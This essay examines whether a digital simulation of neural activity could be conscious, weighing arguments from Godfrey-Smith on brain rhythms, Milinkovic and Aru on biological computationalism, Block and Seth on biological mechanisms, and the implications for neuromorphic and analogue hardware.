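When a simulated cell is at −64 mV, nothing in the computer needs to be at −64 mV. The program stores the voltage as a row of binary digits, and a memory circuit holds each digit as one of two electrical states. A simple program that counted whole millivolts below zero would store −64 mV as 1000000, −63 mV as 0111111 and −62 mV as 0111110. Moving from −64 to −63 mV changes all seven digits, while moving from −63 to −62 mV changes only one. Real simulations use a more complicated format, but the size of the physical change still does not follow the size of the change in voltage. In an analogue device, a larger value is a larger physical quantity, so the physical change does follow the change in value. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes digital from analogue in this way, following the philosopher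 Maley.

The timing can differ as well. One cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 ms, so a program that advances in steps of 0.025 ms needs 1,000 steps for each cycle. If the computer takes 2.5 ms to compute each step, a cycle takes 2.5 seconds, and the pattern in its memory repeats only 0.4 times a second. A computer a hundred times faster would repeat it 40 times a second. Even then, two simulated cells that peak together might not change together in the machine, because a processor may update one before the other.

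The faster computer has a 40 Hz rhythm in a limited sense, since some of its physical states recur every 25 ms. But no electric field strengthens and weakens across the machine as it would across the brain.

A functionalist can point out that the stored numbers are physical causes too. If an engineer changed the stored value of h for one relay cell, the cell might burst instead of firing a single spike, and its neighbours' stored voltages would then change as well. In a film of the network, altering one frame leaves the later frames unchanged. Campero and colleagues draw a similar contrast between an algorithm written on a wall and a computer running it. A running simulation therefore does more than represent the network, because its states depend on one another in the same pattern as the states of the neurons.

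Limited precision is unlikely to be the important difference between simulated and physical rhythms. Near −64 mV, a standard 64-bit number can represent steps of about a hundred-trillionth of a millivolt, far smaller than the random fluctuations in a real neuron. Campero and colleagues note that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate, but nobody has shown that the brain relies on any of them. If the computer lacks something that consciousness needs, it is more likely to be a kind of physical process than greater numerical precision.

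### Godfrey-Smith on spikes and large rhythms

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) proposes that the missing process is a large electrical rhythm. He thinks a computer can reproduce neural firing fairly easily, because one part of a machine can affect another as one cell affects another. But the brain also has slower, more diffuse rhythms, in which ions move back and forth across the membranes of many cells. These rhythms influence when neurons fire and are influenced by the firing, but he thinks they are more than a large-scale description of that firing. A program can calculate them without having them as "part of the machine itself".

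He claims that a brain and a computer do different things, whatever program the computer runs. He does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness. His argument depends on the physical rhythm, and ion channels matter because brains use them to produce it.

The argument depends on the rhythms playing some part in experience. They change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, but many neuroscientists think they are by-products, like the hum of an old computer in Godfrey-Smith's comparison. Oscillators that influence one another tend to synchronise whether or not this serves a function, as pendulum clocks do. The rhythms might also help control the brain's activity without contributing to thought or feeling. As evidence against this view, Godfrey-Smith cites work in which an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised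 and people did better at memory tasks.

That result is some evidence that the rhythms do something, but it doesn't show that a machine would need physical ones. If a rhythm improves memory by changing when neurons fire, a program can include that effect by calculating the electric field from the simulated currents and adjusting each simulated cell's voltage accordingly. To rule out consciousness in a computer running such a program, Godfrey-Smith also needs to claim that the physical rhythm itself contributes to experience, and not only through its effects on firing. Tests of memory or behaviour cannot easily support that claim, because people remember and act through the firing of their neurons.

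He also offers a more speculative argument from everyday experience. A person can attend to one thing while also having a mood, a level of energy and some awareness of background sounds. Large rhythms seem to him suited to explaining this, because many influences modulate them at once. But the same influences would modulate simulated rhythms in the same way. So even if this resemblance favours rhythms over spikes, it gives no reason to prefer physical rhythms to simulated ones.

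Godfrey-Smith accepts that future hardware might have the rhythms. The sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect how the rhythms kept going, and each node of the network would need something like a cell membrane. Such a machine might not be fully alive. He knows of no existing hardware that meets these requirements.

### Attention in flies

Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from animals with very different brains. Flies, bees and octopuses have rhythms similar to ours, and theirs also vary with sleep, anaesthesia and attention.

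The fly experiment he describes in most detail is by Grabowska and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*. They recorded local field potentials, the combined electrical signals of many cells near an electrode, from a part of the fruit fly's brain that helps it navigate and make decisions. When a fly attended to an object, its brain responded more strongly to that object's features. Oscillations of 20 to 30 Hz also locked to the features, keeping a steady timing relative to them. When the researchers activated a reward circuit that uses neuropeptide F, the flies switched their attention to objects they had been ignoring. According to the 2021 review *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, activating the circuit also strengthened the locking of the oscillations.

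The experiment links the oscillations closely to attention but does not show that they cause it. Activating the reward circuit could have changed the flies' attention and their oscillations separately, or changed the attention first and the oscillations as a result. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that altering the oscillations directly would be more convincing. Field potentials also come largely from currents at synapses, so a stronger rhythm may just be what an electrode records when more cells are active in synchrony.

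It is also uncertain whether the oscillations have anything to do with awareness. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes similar recordings in which activity at 20 to 30 Hz grew stronger when researchers paired an object with the smell of banana. The review treats this as a possible sign that the fly experienced the object, but adds that the fly's brain might have been sorting stimuli automatically, in a way that had evolved.

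Finding the same association in many species does not settle whether the rhythms are by-products. If attention makes neurons fire together, and neurons firing together always produce a rhythm, the association will appear in any animal with neurons and attention. Godfrey-Smith notes that jellyfish-like animals, which are probably not conscious, also have simple rhythms. As with the inferior olive, this suggests that a rhythm alone is not enough for consciousness.

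### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru (2026) accept that the brain computes but deny that it computes the way a digital machine does. Their view, biological computationalism, attributes three features to the brain's computation.

Biological computation is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes both depend on and alter continuous changes in voltage, ion concentration and electric fields. Its scales are also inseparable. In a computer, a layer of standard instructions lets the same program run on different circuits, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. The brain has no such layer, and a change in its ion channels can change the computation. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their paper's claim that "the substrate is the algorithm".

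The third feature is that limited energy shapes the computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Some neurons send graded voltages instead of spikes, which can carry more information per second with less energy. Others adjust their firing by changing their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, because each spike then uses less energy. Milinkovic and Aru argue that a brain with so little power doesn't have the energy for separate layers, so it reuses the same processes at several scales.

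The theory rests mainly on continuous dynamics and the coupling between scales, and ion channels and rhythms are examples of both. In a talk about the paper, Milinkovic said that biological systems are continuous, that digital systems only approximate continuity, and that computing time in the brain is physical time. The simulated thalamocortical network would therefore not meet the theory's conditions, even if every voltage were right. However, the theory does not require living tissue. In their summary for Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru say they are not making a "biology or nothing" argument, and in the talk Milinkovic described the features as "at best necessary" for consciousness.

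Milinkovic also presented some evidence linking the coupling between scales to consciousness. He and his colleagues measured how strongly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The dependence was higher in waking than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine, which often causes vivid experiences, did not always reduce it. These results fit the theory, but the dependence was also lower in REM sleep than in waking, even though people dream during REM sleep.

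The measurements are not evidence against the computer either. If researchers applied the same measure to the voltages in an accurate simulation, they would get nearly the same result as from the brain. To exclude the computer, Milinkovic and Aru would have to apply the measure to the machine's own circuits and explain why those should be measured instead of the simulated voltages.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the connection between the three features and consciousness "remains somewhat implicit". Milinkovic's talk suggests one connection. A conscious system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and continuous processes may help mark the boundary. Some fish, for example, send out electric pulses and sense how their surroundings distort the resulting field. But a robot with digital sensors could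 also learn where its body ends, so the example shows that continuous fields are useful for this task, not that they are necessary.

Similarly, the energy limit may explain why evolution gave brains this organisation without being part of what makes them conscious. If engineers built a machine with the same organisation and plugged it into the mains, it is hard to see why an unlimited energy supply would remove its experience.

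*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why this should be true of consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as controlling movement. Neurons control movement with the same ions and under the same energy limits, but few people think a digital controller only simulates moving a robot's arm.

### Mechanisms and living cells

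One answer to Lau is that people judge a controller by the movement it produces, whereas consciousness may not consist in producing anything. Block defends this possibility in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) by distinguishing roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the mechanism that carries it out. Electronic circuits, relays and gears can all multiply two numbers, so multiplication is a role with many realizers. Block suggests that consciousness might depend on the realizer as well as the role.

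Block explained the idea on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without anything freezing, but a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or more like reasoning. He said he has no strong evidence for his biological hypothesis, but called it "equally plausible" with functionalism.

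In Block's version, consciousness depends on a mechanism below the level of computation. He told Mindscape that ions other than the ones neurons use, or perhaps even silicon, might support a similar mechanism. His main candidate is the combination of electrical and chemical signalling in nervous systems, and he does not give rhythm a special place. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal kingdom, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system. The animals that people seriously consider conscious, from insects to mammals, also use chemical synapses throughout their nervous systems.

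This pattern is interesting, but chemical synapses also make learning and inhibition easier. They might have led to complex behaviour, and perhaps to consciousness, because of what they allow a nervous system to compute. If so, a program could reproduce what matters about them.

*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a reply to Block from a functionalist blog, asks what the crucial mechanism is and what problem it would solve. It also points out that every realizer has a role of its own at a lower level. A T-type channel, for instance, helps to realize a burst, but the equations for m and h describe the channel itself by what it does. The dispute would then be about which level of organisation matters, and a more detailed program could always include another level. Block answers that the levels must end in something that is not computation. That seems right, but it does not show that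 consciousness depends on anything at such a low level.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth distinguishes three things that the word "simulation" can blur: simulating a mechanism by running a computation that describes it; physically implementing more of the mechanism, for example in analogue hardware; and realising another property, such as consciousness. A machine that does either of the first two might or might not do the third. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is disputed.

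Some people reply that a simulated person would get wet in simulated rain. Seth answers that this assumes what it has to prove, because the simulated person feels wet only if a computation can have feelings. His answer works against that reply. But the rainstorm example shows only that simulations lack some properties of what they simulate. They keep others, such as the ability to play chess, so the example doesn't prove that a computation can't have feelings.

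Seth lists electric fields, fine timing and freely spreading chemical signals among the processes that might lie outside computation in the standard sense. He groups Llinás's theory with others that can be read as theories about dynamics, and observes that such theories generally leave open whether the same dynamics in another material would be enough for consciousness. He himself thinks consciousness depends on being alive, a view that does not rest mainly on ion channels or rhythms. In his account, the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals, and the most basic purpose of these predictions is to keep the body alive. Each neuron also continually maintains itself. For example, some apparently spontaneous spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so its signalling partly serves its own survival.

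The simulated network has nothing to maintain, because the harmful chemicals it calculates cannot harm it. This is a real physical difference, and clearer than the one between an exact continuous voltage and a very precise number. But a physical difference does not by itself show that consciousness requires biology, as *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) points out in discussing such processes. Seth's case rests on how well self-maintenance explains features of experience. It explains moods and feelings about the body better than features like the colour of an object, which have less to do with survival.

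### Objections to functionalism and objections to digital consciousness

These views conflict with computational functionalism to different extents. To compare such objections, Campero and colleagues sort 14 of them by level and by force. The level is whether an objection concerns what a system does with its inputs, which algorithm it uses, or how it is physically built. The force is rated by degree. A degree 1 objection challenges functionalism but leaves open whether a digital computer could be conscious. A degree 2 objection implies that digital consciousness is unlikely in practice, and a degree 3 objection implies that it is impossible. Campero, Aru and their two coauthors disagree about which objections succeed.

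A speed requirement has only degree 1. Standard theories of computation count steps and ignore how long each one takes, so if consciousness requires 40 cycles per second in real time, those theories leave out a necessary condition. Shiller asks what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation halfway through for 1,000 years. But a fast enough digital computer would meet the requirement, and a functionalist could add timing to the definition of the right computation.

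A requirement for analogue processing has degree 3, although it concerns the algorithm and is compatible with a broad functionalism. Milinkovic and Aru's hybrid computation fits best here. They can agree that consciousness is a matter of computation and still hold that no digital computer performs the right kind. Their claim about inseparable scales belongs at the physical level, close to what Campero and colleagues call biological complexity.

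Campero and colleagues also put earlier work by Godfrey-Smith and Seth under biological complexity, with degree 2. This still seems right for Seth, who considers conscious AI unlikely on its current path but doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. Godfrey-Smith's 2026 argument is harder to place. He says only that large physical rhythms are "part of the story", which fits degree 2. The stronger claim that they are necessary would mean an ordinary computer cannot be conscious, which is degree 3.

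Block's hypothesis also belongs at the physical level. It would have degree 3 if the mechanism turned out to be one that digital circuits cannot have, such as mixed electrical and chemical signalling. Block is only modestly confident in the hypothesis, but an objection's degree describes what would follow if it were correct.

The classification also shows that rhythms can feature in theories on both sides of the debate over whether computers could be conscious. Campero and colleagues note that oscillating dynamics are compatible with functionalism, and that some machine learning researchers have used such dynamics to explain why conscious states are so rich and hard to describe. But they also discuss Johnjoe McFadden, who holds that the brain's electromagnetic field unifies experience and predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. A functionalist could agree with McFadden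 about every oscillation in the brain and still disagree with him about whether the simulated network could be conscious.

### Neuromorphic and analogue hardware

Campero and colleagues point out that an argument against digital consciousness need not apply to neuromorphic machines. But "neuromorphic" covers very different devices. Intel's Loihi 2 sends spikes between its units but calculates each unit's voltage digitally. In an analogue chip, like those Abu-Hassan and colleagues fitted to rat neurons, voltages physically rise and fall.

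| Feature | Ordinary computer in real time | Digital spiking chip | Analogue chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that affect one another in the right pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right speed | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Continuously changing physical voltage for each cell | No | No | Yes |
| Large physical rhythm that acts back on the units | No | No | Only if designed to |
| Chemical signalling | No | No | No |
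| Self-maintenance | No | No | No |

Moving the thalamocortical network from an ordinary computer to a digital spiking chip would therefore make little difference on any of these views. Moving it to an analogue chip would meet part of Milinkovic and Aru's requirements, because the chip would combine continuous voltages with discrete spikes. It would probably not meet their requirement about scales, since engineers design most chips so that stray physical effects do not disturb the computation.

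However, artificial hardware can lose this separation. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson configured programmable chips using a process modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Their function was inseparable from their physical details, as Milinkovic and Aru say of the brain, but nobody would call them conscious for that reason. This agrees with Milinkovic's remark that the features are not sufficient. The experiments also suggest that a machine could have such features by accident, so their presence alone would be weak evidence of anything like a mind.

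An analogue chip would still lack the large rhythms that interest Godfrey-Smith, unless its units influenced one another through a shared field. Engineers could instead try to add a shared field to the ordinary computer by connecting it to a tank of salt water full of electrodes, which would produce the field that the simulation calculates in real time. Sensors could measure this field and feed the measurements back into the simulation, so that the field affected when the simulated cells fired. Ions would move back and forth in a large physical rhythm, and the rhythm and the simulated spikes would influence each other.

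Adding the tank seems unlikely to make an unconscious computer conscious. Godfrey-Smith could reject the tank because he asks for hardware whose own parts sustain the rhythm, with something like a membrane at each node. But then a physical rhythm that interacts with spikes is not enough, and he would have to explain why the way the machine produces the rhythm matters to experience.
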